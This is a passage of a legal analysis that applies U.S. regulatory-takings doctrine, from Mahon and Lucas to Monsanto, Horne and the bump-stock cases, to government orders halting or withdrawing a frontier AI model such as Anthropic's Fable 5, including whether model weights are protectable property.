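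Brandeis put some weight on the fact that the state neither took possession of the coal nor used it. A federal judge in Kansas, David Brewer, had already rejected that kind of argument in 1886, in a brewery case that the Supreme Court effectively overruled in *Mugler* a year later. *State of Kansas v. Walruff* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) reprints part of his opinion. Brewer wrote that the public does gain from a ban, since the public closes the brewery for its own benefit. The government also doesn't usually continue the old use when it takes land by eminent domain, just as a railroad that condemns a strip of farmland does not grow crops on it.

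The comparison is not exact, because Kansas did not acquire the brewery as the railroad acquires the land. But Brewer was right that the owner may be no better off. He asked what a flour mill would be worth to an owner who could never run it. Holmes relied on the same idea when he compared a ban on profitable mining to destroying the coal.

Brewer did not deny that Kansas could ban brewing. He wrote that anyone who built a brewery after the ban did so at their own risk, but that the state had to pay those who had built earlier. This compromise would have protected Mugler and Hadacheck. It would also have raised the cost of responding to any danger that people discovered only after an industry had grown up around it.

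#### Whether the danger really ends

The requirement to lift the ban once the danger has passed suits coal, which keeps its value underground, better than it suits other property. Virginia could not put the Millers' trees back, and an AI model could be obsolete by the time the government allowed its return. Brandeis also did not explain who would decide that a danger had ended, or how an owner could force the state to reconsider.

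### Who decides what is noxious

A legislature that can avoid paying by declaring a use harmful has an obvious reason to do so. Brewer gave three examples. A factory in his own city made glucose, which some people considered unhealthy. Many good people disapproved of playing cards because gamblers used them. And a legislature that wanted farmers to grow corn instead of wheat might forbid the milling of flour. He saw no legal difference between closing these businesses and closing a brewery. He answered the objection that no legislature would go so far by saying that courts have to ask what a legislature could do. Holmes similarly warned in *Mahon* that people naturally extend the police power "until at last private property disappears."

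Harlan had tried to deal with this in *Mugler* by writing that a law would not qualify if its real object was to deprive owners of their property "under the guise of police regulation." In practice this limit has been weak. Bayne finds that courts applying the exception asked only whether a law was arbitrary or unreasonable, and that owners rarely won on that ground. In *Euclid*, the 1926 zoning case, the Court counted "the evils of over-crowding" among the harms that a town could prevent.

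Bayne also quotes the legal scholar William Stoebuck, who called the test a "tautologous restatement" of the rule that a valid use of the police power is not a taking. This criticism is serious because the Takings Clause governs when the government must pay for lawful actions. If a law's validity were enough to defeat a claim for payment, the clause would never apply to regulation. The exception must therefore cover less than the whole police power, but Brandeis's phrase "public health, safety or morals" does not narrow it much, since "morals" alone could cover Brewer's playing cards.

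### The argument about warnings

Brandeis gave two replies to Holmes's point that a warning would have kept residents safe. First, the legislature and the state's highest court knew local conditions better than the justices did and had concluded that warnings were not enough. Second, the Act also protected schools, hospitals, streets and gas pipes, for which a warning would do little.

The second reply is stronger because a city cannot close its streets and hospitals whenever a company digs, even though a family can leave its house for a few weeks. Holmes's point is more convincing for the Mahons themselves, who had been warned and whose remaining loss was mostly financial.

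Brandeis also defended the exemption for coal owners who owned the surface too. He reasoned that such owners would usually avoid collapsing their own buildings, so the legislature had less need to restrict their mining. This is plausible, although a tenant of the coal company would have less reason to rely on it.

Brandeis's deference to the legislature had support in the earlier *Hadacheck* decision, where the Court accepted that something short of a ban might have been enough but said it had no means of finding out. A developer would face this deference if it argued that the government should have asked for a better safeguard before ordering a model offline.

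### *Keystone*: a similar law survives

In 1966 Pennsylvania passed another law against subsidence, this time covering bituminous (soft) coal. It protected public buildings, homes and cemeteries that already existed, and state officials generally required companies to leave half the coal beneath them in place. An association of mine operators and four companies sued in 1982, arguing that *Mahon* had already settled the matter. They lost 5–4 in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Keystone Bituminous v. DeBenedictis* (1987).

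Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the Kohler Act had served private interests, while the new law protected public health, the environment and local tax revenue. The new law had no exemption for coal owners who also owned the surface. He called the banned mining "akin to a public nuisance," and held that the state could stop it even though earlier surface owners had signed away their claims for damage. He also denied that *Mahon* had overruled *Mugler* and *Hadacheck*, noting that Holmes himself had joined the decision in *Miller*.

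Stevens then used reciprocity more broadly than Holmes had. He wrote that each of us bears some restrictions on our property and benefits greatly from the restrictions on everyone else's. This version of reciprocity is close to Brandeis's remark about living in a civilized community, and it is so broad that almost any regulation would satisfy it.

In a footnote, Stevens suggested that Holmes and Brandeis had disagreed less than people think. Brandeis believed that a state has an absolute right to ban a public nuisance. According to Stevens, Holmes did not contest that and denied only that the Kohler Act was such a ban. *Mahon* gives this reading some support, since Holmes wrote that damage to a single house is not a public nuisance. But Holmes also questioned how far the government could go even in blowing up a house to stop a fire, which he would have had little reason to do if he accepted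 an absolute right to stop public dangers.

#### Less than 2 percent of the coal

In addition to the nuisance argument, the majority relied on the limited loss the companies had shown. The companies reported that between 1966 and 1982 the law had made them leave just under 27 million tons of coal in 13 mines, less than 2 percent of the more than 1.46 billion tons those mines held. In the worst-affected mine the figure was 9.4 percent. None of the companies claimed that any mine had become unprofitable. Their case was harder to win because they had chosen to challenge the law as written, before presenting evidence of what it did to particular mines.

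With losses this small, the companies would probably have lost under Holmes's test too, if the court compared the lost coal with the whole mine. *Keystone* therefore supports Brandeis less strongly than its language suggests. The majority endorsed his argument but did not have to decide whether a state could destroy all of a property's value without paying.

#### Rehnquist's dissent

Chief Justice William Rehnquist thought the differences between the two Pennsylvania laws "verge on the trivial." He did not accept that the Kohler Act served only private interests, because its preamble listed wrecked streets, collapsed schools and the loss of human life. His argument is the stronger one, since Scranton's photographs of caved-in streets, which the justices had before them in 1922, are hard to reconcile with the majority's description of the Act.

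Rehnquist accepted that the government can stop a nuisance without paying, but wanted to keep the exception narrow. One limit he drew from the earlier cases was that the law had to have a specific and narrow purpose, such as stopping a particular danger. He thought the 1966 law went further because it was also meant to promote economic development and protect the tax base.

Rehnquist's other limit on the exception was that the Court had never used it to excuse the complete destruction of a property's value. Mugler still had a building, the Millers still had their wood, and the gravel pit's owner had a lot worth as much as before. But the coal companies could do nothing with the 27 million tons of coal. Rehnquist treated that coal as a separate piece of property and would have made the state pay for it.

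This second limit accurately describes most of the earlier cases, but Rehnquist did not explain why the government should owe more for stopping a danger when the property has no safe use. In Brandeis's gas example, Pennsylvania would owe nothing to a company that could still farm the surface, but might have to buy out a company that owned only the coal. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court nevertheless moved toward Rehnquist's position, holding that a government must pay when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless the state's property or nuisance law already forbade the use.

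## How current law combines the two ideas

Courts now use both Holmes's idea and Brandeis's, but at different points in a case. For most restrictions, they weigh the owner's loss together with the government's reasons, using a test from a 1978 case about a railroad station. If a restriction leaves land with no economic use, the government must pay whatever its reasons, unless it can show that the owner never had a right to the forbidden use. Several federal appeals courts also recognize a much broader exemption for the police power, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court again declined to decide whether it exists.

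### *Penn Central*: loss and purpose in one test

In 1967 New York City named Grand Central Terminal a landmark, so its owner, the Penn Central railroad company, needed a city commission's approval to change the exterior. The next year Penn Central leased the space above the station to a developer who wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories and promised at least $3 million a year in rent once it was finished. The commission rejected two designs. One would have set the tower on top of the station's ornate facade, which the commission called "an aesthetic joke," and the other would have torn down part of the facade.

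The company sued, arguing that the city had taken its right to build. Preservationists and planners waited anxiously for the result, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Historic Preservation and the Takings Issue* (1978). The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company, 6–3, in *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978).

Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the Court had no set formula for identifying a regulatory taking and decided each case on its facts. He named three factors that courts still use: the economic impact on the owner, how much the regulation interferes with "distinct investment-backed expectations," and the character of the government's action. He did not say how much weight each should get.

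Economic impact is a weaker form of Holmes's idea, because a large loss is now only one consideration. This factor weighed against the railroad anyway. It could keep running the station as it had for 65 years, and it accepted that the station could earn a reasonable return. The city also let it transfer its unused building rights to nearby land, and the commission had not ruled out a smaller tower.

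Brennan mainly explained the character factor by saying that a court should find a taking more readily when the government physically invades property than when a public program adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life." This distinction preserves Brandeis's point that Pennsylvania had neither occupied the coal nor used it. Later courts have also considered the government's purpose under this factor, which brings in more of Brandeis's argument.

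In *Rose Acre Farms v. United States* (2009), for example, the Federal Circuit rejected a claim by an egg producer whose farms investigators had linked to salmonella outbreaks. Federal rules kept the company from selling those farms' eggs fresh, so it had to sell them for pasteurizing at a lower price. The court gave considerable weight to protecting public health, but it also examined the company's losses, which Brandeis would not have done.

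Brennan also changed Brandeis's idea in a footnote about the brickyard, the cedars and the gravel pit. He wrote that the owners had done nothing blameworthy and that the Court had not really relied on any "noxious" quality in their activities. In his view, the government won those cases because each restriction served a policy that would benefit the public widely and applied to all similar property. A city could therefore use the old nuisance cases to defend a landmark law that blocks an office tower, which nobody considers a nuisance.

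Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent that the nuisance exception was "not coterminous with the police power itself." He also pointed out that the city had placed the burden on the owners of a few hundred landmarks for the benefit of everyone else. His objection has some force because preserving a station is much easier to describe as providing a public benefit than as preventing a harm. But the railroad's loss was modest, so the case did not show whether Brennan's reading would also defeat a claim by an owner who had lost nearly everything.

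### *Lucas*: paying for a total loss

That question reached the Court in a case about two lots that David Lucas owned in South Carolina. The lots were about 300 feet from the beach, and the owners next door had already built houses. When Lucas bought the lots, no law stopped him from building there too. After the state banned building, a trial court found that the lots had become "valueless" and ordered the state to pay $1,232,387.50.

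South Carolina's highest court reversed the award. Because Lucas had not disputed that the ban was valid, it accepted the legislature's finding of harm.

The Supreme Court ruled for Lucas in 1992. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that a regulation that denies all economically beneficial use of land requires payment, without the usual weighing of the public interest. He reasoned that an owner who can do nothing profitable with land is in much the same position as one whose land the government has taken, and is unlikely to get a fair return from restrictions on the neighbors. He gave less weight to Holmes's worry about the cost of paying for every loss, because total losses are rare. He was also suspicious of laws that require owners to leave land in its natural state, because a government could use them to get a nature reserve for free while claiming to prevent harm.

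#### Why the legislature's finding did not settle the matter

Scalia accepted that many earlier opinions had said a government could stop "harmful or noxious uses" without paying. He treated this language as an early attempt to explain why regulation can reduce property values without compensation. By 1992 the Court allowed such reductions for many purposes besides stopping harm, so the language no longer distinguished regulations that require payment from those that do not.

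He also thought judges could not distinguish preventing a harm from providing a benefit without making a value judgment, since South Carolina's ban could be described either way. If the state could avoid payment by describing the ban as harm prevention, Scalia wrote in a footnote, the test would be "whether the legislature has a stupid staff." He added that governments would then almost always escape the rule, and that Holmes's limit on the police power would mean very little (opinion as reproduced by FindLaw).

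Scalia's argument is a good reason not to let a legislature's description of its own law decide who pays, but it is a weaker reason to ignore harm altogether. Some cases are hard to classify, but poisonous gas drifting into a town is clearly a harm, and Scalia needed a way to deal with such cases.

#### How complete the loss must be

Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that, under this rule, an owner who loses 95 percent of the land's value may get nothing, while one who loses all of it is paid in full. Scalia replied that the owner who loses 95 percent could still sue under *Penn Central*, and that takings law already contains equally abrupt differences. For example, if the government builds a highway across one farm and ruins the value of the farm beside it, it pays only the first farmer.

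Few owners can prove a total loss. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the state refused to let an owner fill wetlands for a beach club, and he claimed about $3.15 million. Part of his land was still worth $200,000 as a building site, so the Court held that he had not lost all economic use and sent the case back for analysis under *Penn Central*. A year later, in *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Court refused to treat a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe as a total loss, since the land would recover its value when the moratorium ended. An order lasting less than three weeks, as the Fable 5 order did, would fall well short of a total loss.

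Lucas might have lost if South Carolina had contested the valuation in time. Justice Harry Blackmun noted in dissent that Lucas could still camp on the lots or sell them to a neighbor. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, also doubted that beachfront land could be worth nothing. Scalia's rule concerns land, and he wrote that owners of personal property should expect less protection from new regulation.

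### The background-principles defense

Scalia left governments one defense even when an owner has lost everything. They owe nothing if the owner's title never included the forbidden use, because a government cannot take a right the owner did not have.

To use this defense, the government must identify existing principles of property or nuisance law that forbid the use the owner intends, in the property's present circumstances. The new restriction may do no more than a court could already have done in a nuisance suit, whether a private one by neighbors or a public one by the state. Scalia also mentioned cases of actual necessity, in which the law excuses anyone who destroys property to stop a fire or a similarly grave threat. A legislature's statement that the use is against the public interest is not enough, and neither is the general maxim that people must not use their property to injure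 others.

Scalia took the factors for the nuisance inquiry from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law that judges often consult:

- how much harm the activity threatens to public land and resources or to neighboring property;
- how much social value the activity has, and whether it suits the place where the owner wants to carry it on;
- how easily the owner, the government or the neighbors could avoid the harm.

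The common law probably permits a use if similar owners have long used their property in the same way, or if the government still lets others do what it forbids the claimant to do. Under this approach, unlike in *Hadacheck*, it would matter that the Fable 5 order bound only one company.

Scalia added an important qualification. Changed circumstances or "new knowledge" can make a use impermissible that the law previously allowed.

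#### The nuclear plant on a fault

Scalia gave the example of a company that the government orders to remove its nuclear power plant after someone discovers that the plant sits on an earthquake fault. The government owes the company nothing, even if the order destroys the land's only productive use. Scalia reasoned that running a nuclear plant on a fault was always unlawful, even though nobody knew the fault was there, and that the order merely made this explicit.

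The example restores much of what Brandeis wanted, since the government can stop the dangerous use without paying even for a total loss. The two approaches differ mainly in who decides. Brandeis deferred to the legislature unless it acted unreasonably, while Scalia required a court to find that existing law already forbade the use.

The phrase "always unlawful" is not entirely convincing, because the company may have held every required license, and before the discovery no neighbor could have persuaded a judge to close the plant. It is more accurate to say that the law always forbade creating a grave danger, and that the discovery showed the plant to be one. On this reading, evidence of the danger is crucial. Geologists can locate a fault, but a government predicting a disaster may have much less evidence.

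#### Objections from both sides of the vote

Kennedy thought that in a complex society, nuisance law was too narrow a limit on what governments may do without paying, and that states must be able to respond to new conditions with new rules. Blackmun saw "nothing magical in the reasoning of judges long dead" and argued that common-law judges had made the same value judgments about harm that Scalia would not accept from legislatures.

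Blackmun was right that nuisance law involves value judgments, since social value is one of its factors. But judges developed it over many disputes between private parties, without knowing which side a future government would want to favor. A legislature writing a new law knows whose property it is restricting and how much it would save by not paying.

Later events in South Carolina support this concern. The state's highest court found no common-law principle that would have stopped Lucas from building. The state then bought the lots and offered them for sale to builders, which suggests that it was less worried about new houses once it had to bear the cost of preventing them.

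### Whether the order has to work

For 25 years the Court also used a formula under which a regulation was a taking if it did not "substantially advance" a legitimate public interest. Chevron used it to challenge a Hawaii law meant to keep gasoline prices down by capping the rent oil companies could charge dealers who leased their service stations. After hearing economists for both sides, a trial judge concluded that the law would not keep prices down and declared it a taking, although Chevron conceded that it was still earning a good return on its stations.

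In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously dropped the formula from takings law. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the various takings tests are all meant to identify regulations equivalent to a direct appropriation, and that courts can't tell from a law's effectiveness how heavily it burdens an owner. An effective law may cost an owner far more than a useless one. She added that courts should strike down a law so arbitrary that it violates due process, and that the government can't save such a law by paying compensation.

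Under *Lingle*, Anthropic's finding that weaker models could write the same exploit as Fable 5 would not by itself show a taking. It might help to show that the order was arbitrary, which would be a reason to cancel it. The finding would matter more if the government relied on nuisance law, because a court would then have to consider how much risk of harm the model posed and whether a lesser measure would have prevented that harm.

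### Physical takings and their limits

Physical takings follow a stricter rule. California let union organizers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this was a per se taking because the state had given outsiders a right to enter the growers' land. The growers did not have to prove any particular loss of value.

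Chief Justice John Roberts then explained why the ruling would not make every official entry a taking. Owners have never had an absolute right to keep people out, so the government takes nothing when it relies on a longstanding limit on that right. His examples included abating a nuisance, entering property to prevent an imminent public disaster, and making a lawful arrest or search. The government may also, within limits, require health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit.

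*Cedar Point* therefore applies the same defense to physical takings that *Lucas* applied to total losses. The opinion also distinguishes taking property, for the government or for someone else, from restricting the owner's use of it. An order to stop training or selling a model would normally restrict the developer's use of it, so the per se rule for physical takings would not apply.

### Does the police power have a general exemption?

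*Penn Central* and *Lucas* both assume that a government using its police power may have to pay. Some federal appeals courts have nevertheless held that the Takings Clause does not apply to uses of the police power. Most of the recent cases involve officers who wrecked an innocent person's property while looking for a suspect.

#### *Baker* and the necessity rule

In July 2020 a fugitive took a kidnapped 15-year-old girl into Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. He released the girl but stayed inside with a gun. Police fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open the doors and flattened the fence, causing about $50,000 of damage. Everyone agreed that the officers had acted properly, and Baker had done nothing wrong. A jury awarded her nearly $60,000.

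The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, overturned the award in 2023. It held that the government need not pay when it was objectively necessary for officers to damage property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. The court rejected the city's broader request to exempt every use of the police power.

The Supreme Court declined to hear *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2024). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed with that decision but called the question serious. She noted that McKinney would undoubtedly have owed Baker compensation if it had razed the house for a public park, but that Baker had instead paid alone for the public's safety.

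Sotomayor accepted that precedent may support an exception for inevitable destruction. In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879), firefighters destroyed a building to stop a fire from spreading, and the owner got nothing. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Army destroyed oil terminals in the Philippines before an advancing enemy could capture them, and the government did not have to pay. Sotomayor distinguished Baker's house, whose destruction was "necessary, but not inevitable," but left open whether the older cases should cover it.

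A withdrawal order would usually fit these exceptions poorly. The government could not call the loss of the model inevitable, because nothing else threatens to destroy it the way the enemy threatened the oil terminals. The Fifth Circuit's rule would require an active emergency and imminent harm to people. The government might meet that test if attackers were already using a model against a hospital, but a warning that someone could misuse it would probably not be enough.

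#### A split among the appeals courts

Other courts have reached the same result as the Fifth Circuit for different reasons. Harvard Law School's *Police damage to house not compensable under the takings clause* describes a Tennessee case in which police fired 35 tear gas canisters into a woman's home to force out her son, causing $70,000 of damage. In *Slaybaugh v. Rutherford County* (2024), the Sixth Circuit rejected her claim because the common law lets officers use reasonable force to search for and arrest people without paying for the damage. That reasoning resembles the background limits in *Cedar Point*. It would not help a government that orders a company to stop selling software, because such an order involves no search or arrest.

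Police damaged Carlos Pena's Los Angeles print shop while pursuing an armed fugitive. Pena accepted that the officers had acted lawfully. In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (Bennett, 2025), the Ninth Circuit held that reasonable and necessary destruction of this kind falls outside the Takings Clause.

The Seventh Circuit has gone furthest, holding in 2011 that the Takings Clause does not apply when the government damages or keeps property under a power other than eminent domain. Judge Kolar applied that precedent in *Hadley v. City of South Bend* (2025), where police did $16,000 of damage to a woman's home while searching for a fugitive who was not there.

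Two months later the court also relied on the police power to uphold Chicago's practice of towing and disposing of cars over unpaid parking tickets without crediting their value against the debt. The city sold Ryan O'Donnell's car for $273 in scrap when he owed about $524. The court treated the forfeiture as enforcement of the traffic code, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *O'Donnell v. City of Chicago*. No emergency justified the forfeiture, so the ruling shows how much a general police-power exemption could cover.

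By contrast, the Fourth Circuit held in 2021 that acting under the police power does not automatically exempt a government from the clause.

#### The Supreme Court in October 2026

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Hadley's, Pena's and O'Donnell's cases. In a statement in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026), Sotomayor, again joined by Gorsuch, wrote that she had "serious concerns" about the Chicago ruling. But she agreed with the denial because she wanted the lower courts to consider the question further and thought this case was a poor one for resolving it. According to Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026), she also objected that few of the decisions explain where a police-power exception comes from.

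In denying review, the Court did not endorse any of the lower courts' rules. Reason's *The Occasional Left-Right Sotomayor-Gorsuch Alliance on Liberty-Related Cert. Opinions* (2026) notes that the Court needs four votes to take a case, and only two justices have signed these statements. A takings decision from the previous term does not settle the matter either, because it concerned how much a county owed after selling a home for unpaid taxes (National League of Cities, *2025-2026 Supreme Court Term Roundup*, 2026).

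#### The rule in federal claims

A developer suing the United States would face a Federal Circuit precedent, *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008). In that case, prosecutors seized a wholesaler's drugs as evidence against someone else and held them until they expired. The wholesaler was innocent, but the court found no taking because the government had acted under its police power. The government could argue that it likewise owes nothing when an AI model loses its value while an order is in force.

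The developer would have a good reply. *AmeriSource* concerned property that prosecutors had seized for a criminal case, and the same court had ordered payment in *Yancey* for a poultry quarantine, which is clearly a use of the police power. A general exemption for the police power would also be hard to reconcile with *Mahon*, since the Kohler Act was itself a police-power law. The government's argument would be stronger if it had seized a company's servers as evidence than if it had only told the company to stop selling access to a model.

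### The order of the questions

These rules produce a rough sequence for a takings claim over an order to an AI developer:

1. The court first asks whether officials had authority to issue the order, because a takings claim assumes that they did.
2. It then asks what the developer owned and whether that ownership included the forbidden use. Scalia called this inquiry "logically antecedent." The government can raise nuisance law and other background principles here, and it could also argue for a police-power exemption.
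3. If the developer did own the right, the court asks whether the government seized or physically occupied the property. If so, it usually has to pay, however small the loss.
4. If the government only restricted use, the court asks whether any economically beneficial use remains. For land, a total loss requires payment.
5. In every other case, it applies the three *Penn Central* factors.
6. If it finds a taking, it calculates what the government owes.

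Judges do not always follow this sequence, and often start with the easiest question. If a developer has lost 18 percent of a model's value, the same share that CCA Associates lost on its apartments, a court can reject the claim under *Penn Central* without deciding whether nuisance law already forbade the use. The nuisance question is more likely to decide the case when the developer has lost nearly all of the model's value.

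## What a developer owns, and when an order takes it

The Takings Clause protects only private property, so a developer that sues for payment must identify something it owned and show that the order took it. The Constitution does not define property, so courts look to state law and other existing rules. They have long counted the rights to possess, use and dispose of a thing as property along with the thing itself, which helps a developer that has kept its model but may not use it. But most of what a developer loses under a halt or withdrawal order is future revenue, which courts are reluctant to treat as property.

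### Hardware, contracts and the chance to do business

A developer's chips and data centers are clearly property. But a company ordered to stop training would still possess them, and could use the chips to run its existing models or rent them to someone else. The chips would lose much of their value only if the government stopped every frontier developer at once, because demand for them would then fall. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company owns a contract instead, and may have to keep paying for chips it no longer needs.

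Contracts are property too. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not simply cancel insurance policies that the government had issued to servicemen during the First World War. A developer's contracts with its customers have weaker protection because the government is not a party to them. The closer precedent is *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price, but the government requisitioned the manufacturer's entire output for 1918, and Omnia lost its bargain. The Court denied compensation because the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. A developer that has to cut off its subscribers would probably be denied compensation for those contracts for the same reason.

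A developer's weakest property claim is to the chance to do business. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), a due process case, the Supreme Court said that a company's assets are property but the activity of doing business or making a profit is not. The Federal Circuit had reasoned similarly in *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), after the government revoked a company's permits to import assault rifles. The company still owned its rifles, and its expectation of selling them in the United States had come from the permits. Anthropic could distinguish that case because it had not needed a permit to release Fable 5. But it would still have to connect its lost sales to something it owned, most obviously the model.

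### Why weights probably depend on trade-secret law

Copyright protects the code that engineers write to train and run a model. Musser (2026) points out in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright probably does not protect the weights, because it requires a human author and a mathematical process produces them. Patents cover little more, because a company cannot patent an abstract idea, such as a description of a new algorithm, and because most progress in AI, according to Musser, comes from better data, more computing and know-how, not from inventions that a company could define in a patent application.

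That leaves trade-secret law, which protects information that a company keeps secret and that gives it an advantage over competitors who don't have it. Weights fit this description well. Offering the model to the public does not end the secrecy, because users never receive the weights.

Training methods can also be trade secrets if they are specific enough. Courts accept "nuts and bolts" information such as a recipe more readily than general descriptions, according to *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh 2026). A checkpoint should qualify too, even if the model is not yet good enough to sell, because federal trade-secret law covers information with potential value. The finished model doesn't exist yet, so the developer doesn't own it and can claim only that the order kept it from using its checkpoint and chips to make it.

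A developer can easily lose trade-secret protection. Once it publishes its weights, they are no longer secret, so an order against an open-weight model would probably take less property than an order against a closed one. The law also generally lets competitors work out a secret by studying a product they obtained fairly. Musser notes that AI models are especially exposed to this, because a competitor can train a cheaper model to imitate the answers of an expensive one.

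No court appears to have decided whether the Takings Clause protects model weights. If they are trade secrets, the main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

### *Monsanto* and the right to keep a secret

Monsanto made pesticides, which it had to register with the federal government before selling them. It had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. In 1978 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use one company's data to evaluate a competitor's application, and publish much of the data. Companies got ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients. For most other recent data, a competitor had to offer to pay for use during the first 15 years, and an arbitrator would set the price if the two companies could not agree. Monsanto sued, and a trial court blocked these provisions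 as an uncompensated taking.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Supreme Court, held that the data were property to the extent that Missouri law treated them as trade secrets. He saw many similarities between trade secrets and tangible property. An owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and a bankrupt owner's trustee can take it over. He also relied on the old idea that property includes the products of a person's "labour and invention." All of this reasoning would apply to model weights.

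Whether EPA had taken the property depended on when Monsanto had submitted it:

- Before October 22, 1972, no statute promised applicants that EPA would keep their data secret, so using or publishing the data was not a taking.
- From that date through September 30, 1978, the statute barred EPA from publishing trade secrets or using them for a competitor without the owner's consent. Breaking that promise would be a taking if arbitration did not fully compensate the owner.
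- After September 30, 1978, Monsanto knew how EPA could use the data and submitted them anyway, so there was no taking.

The Court therefore made the result depend on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. It also lifted the trial court's ban on the program, because Monsanto could sue for money afterward. A developer would face the same obstacle if it invoked the Takings Clause to block a federal order rather than to seek payment.

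#### What a trade secret's owner loses

Blackmun wrote that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret. Once competitors can use the information, the owner has lost the property, even if the information is still useful to them. If officials published the weights of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could still sell access to the model, but it would lose its trade secret.

A withdrawal order stops sales of the model but leaves the developer's trade secrets intact. The government could therefore argue that it has taken nothing that trade-secret law protects. The developer could answer, as Holmes reasoned about coal, that property is worth little to an owner who may not use it.

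Blackmun wrote in the opinion that Monsanto had not challenged the government's power to regulate the sale and use of pesticides, and that such a challenge would have failed. In support, he quoted Brandeis's remark in *Mahon* about living in a civilized community.

### Seizing the weights

The clearest taking would be a seizure. A New Deal program required raisin growers in some years to give the government part of their crop for free, to keep the market orderly. The share was 47 percent in the 2002–03 season and 30 percent in the next. The Horne family refused, and turned away the trucks that came for the raisins. The government fined them the value of the missing raisins, about $480,000, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

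In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), eight U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that a federal program requiring growers to give the government part of their raisin crop was a per se taking. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government must pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home." The program was a taking even though the growers might receive a share of the profits when the government sold the raisins.

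The Hornes had conceded that the government could ban raisin sales without a per se taking, and the government thought it strange that they objected to a milder program. Roberts accepted that a seizure and a production limit might cost a grower the same amount, but he held that the Constitution treats them differently. A developer could likewise lose as much from a sales ban as from a seizure but have a much weaker takings claim.

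If federal agents seized the only drives containing a model's weights, that would be a physical taking, like the taking of raisins in *Horne*. It is less clear whether demanding a copy would also be a taking, because the developer would lose exclusive control of the model but could keep running it. *Horne* quotes an 1882 opinion saying that the government may not use a patented invention without paying, which suggests that the government would owe compensation if it ran the copied model for its own purposes. The developer would have a harder time winning compensation if officials kept the copy confidential and used it for safety testing.

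The government might also demand a model's weights as a condition of letting the developer sell access. It similarly argued in *Horne* that raisin growers who disliked the program could plant other crops. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that selling produce is not a special government benefit like the permit to sell hazardous chemicals in *Monsanto*. Frontier models fall somewhere between the raisins in *Horne* and the pesticides in *Monsanto*. The condition would be easier to defend if a licensing law already treated models as hazardous products.

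### Ordering deletion: the bump-stock cases

Courts might not treat an order to delete weights as a seizure, mainly because the order would give the government nothing to use or sell. Echeverria, a property scholar, argues that the strict rule for appropriations protects citizens from being exploited for the government's purposes. On that view, deletion is less objectionable than seizure, though it may be worse for the owner because the government could return seized weights.

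The closest modern cases concern bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire rapidly. In 2017 a gunman using them killed 58 people in Las Vegas. The federal firearms bureau had allowed their sale, but in December 2018 it classified them as machine guns, which federal law bans. Owners who did not destroy them or leave them at a bureau office within 90 days faced prosecution.

#### From *McCutchen* to the revived claims

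According to a Federalist Society article, courts held in several early rulings that the ban was a use of the police power and therefore not a taking. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit also found no taking, but for a different reason. It held that the owners' title had always been subject to the statute banning machine guns, so they had never had a right to keep or transfer the devices against a valid application of that statute. Judge Evan Wallach agreed only with the outcome. In his opinion, excerpted on the Fed Circuit Blog (2021), he preferred the police-power explanation because he did not want to extend a doctrine about land to dangerous weapons.

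Then the Supreme Court removed the basis for *McCutchen* by holding in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that bump stocks are not machine guns and striking down the rule. The owners revived their claims, and the government argued that it had not seized anything. A U.S. Court of Federal Claims judge rejected that argument in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2025). He relied on *Horne*, where the growers still had their raisins but faced a legal demand to give them up, and concluded that the government can take property without using force.

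The same judge of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims went further in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026). Slide Fire, which held the patents on modern bump stocks, said it had destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks worth $350 to $1,200 each, or about $30 million in total at the lowest price. The judge let its claim for them proceed as a physical taking. He also let Slide Fire claim that the ban had taken its patents, copyright and trademark by making them useless, and he thought the facts it alleged could amount to a total loss under *Lucas*.

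The Slide Fire ruling is the best recent one for an AI developer, because it allows a claim that a product ban took the intellectual property behind the product. But the judge decided only that Slide Fire could continue its suit, and the government has a good argument that the ban did not take the patents. A patent lets its owner stop others from making an invention, but does not guarantee that the owner can sell it. The ban left the right to stop others intact, just as a withdrawal order would leave a trade secret intact.

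A takings claim requires that officials had authority to act. The firearms bureau in this case had misread its statute, but the judge, following a 2024 Federal Circuit decision, still treated the rule as authorized for takings purposes. So a takings claim over the order could survive even if a court ruled that export law never covered Fable 5.

#### Maryland's ban

Maryland banned bump stocks by statute in 2018. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), the Fourth Circuit held 2–1 that the ban was not a per se taking. Owners could no longer keep the devices in Maryland, but they did not have to give them to the state or to anyone it chose. The majority also refused to apply *Lucas*, the rule on total loss of value, to personal property. Judge Julius Richardson dissented and would have let the takings claim continue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. *Cargill* interpreted only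 the federal statute, so it did not affect the result.

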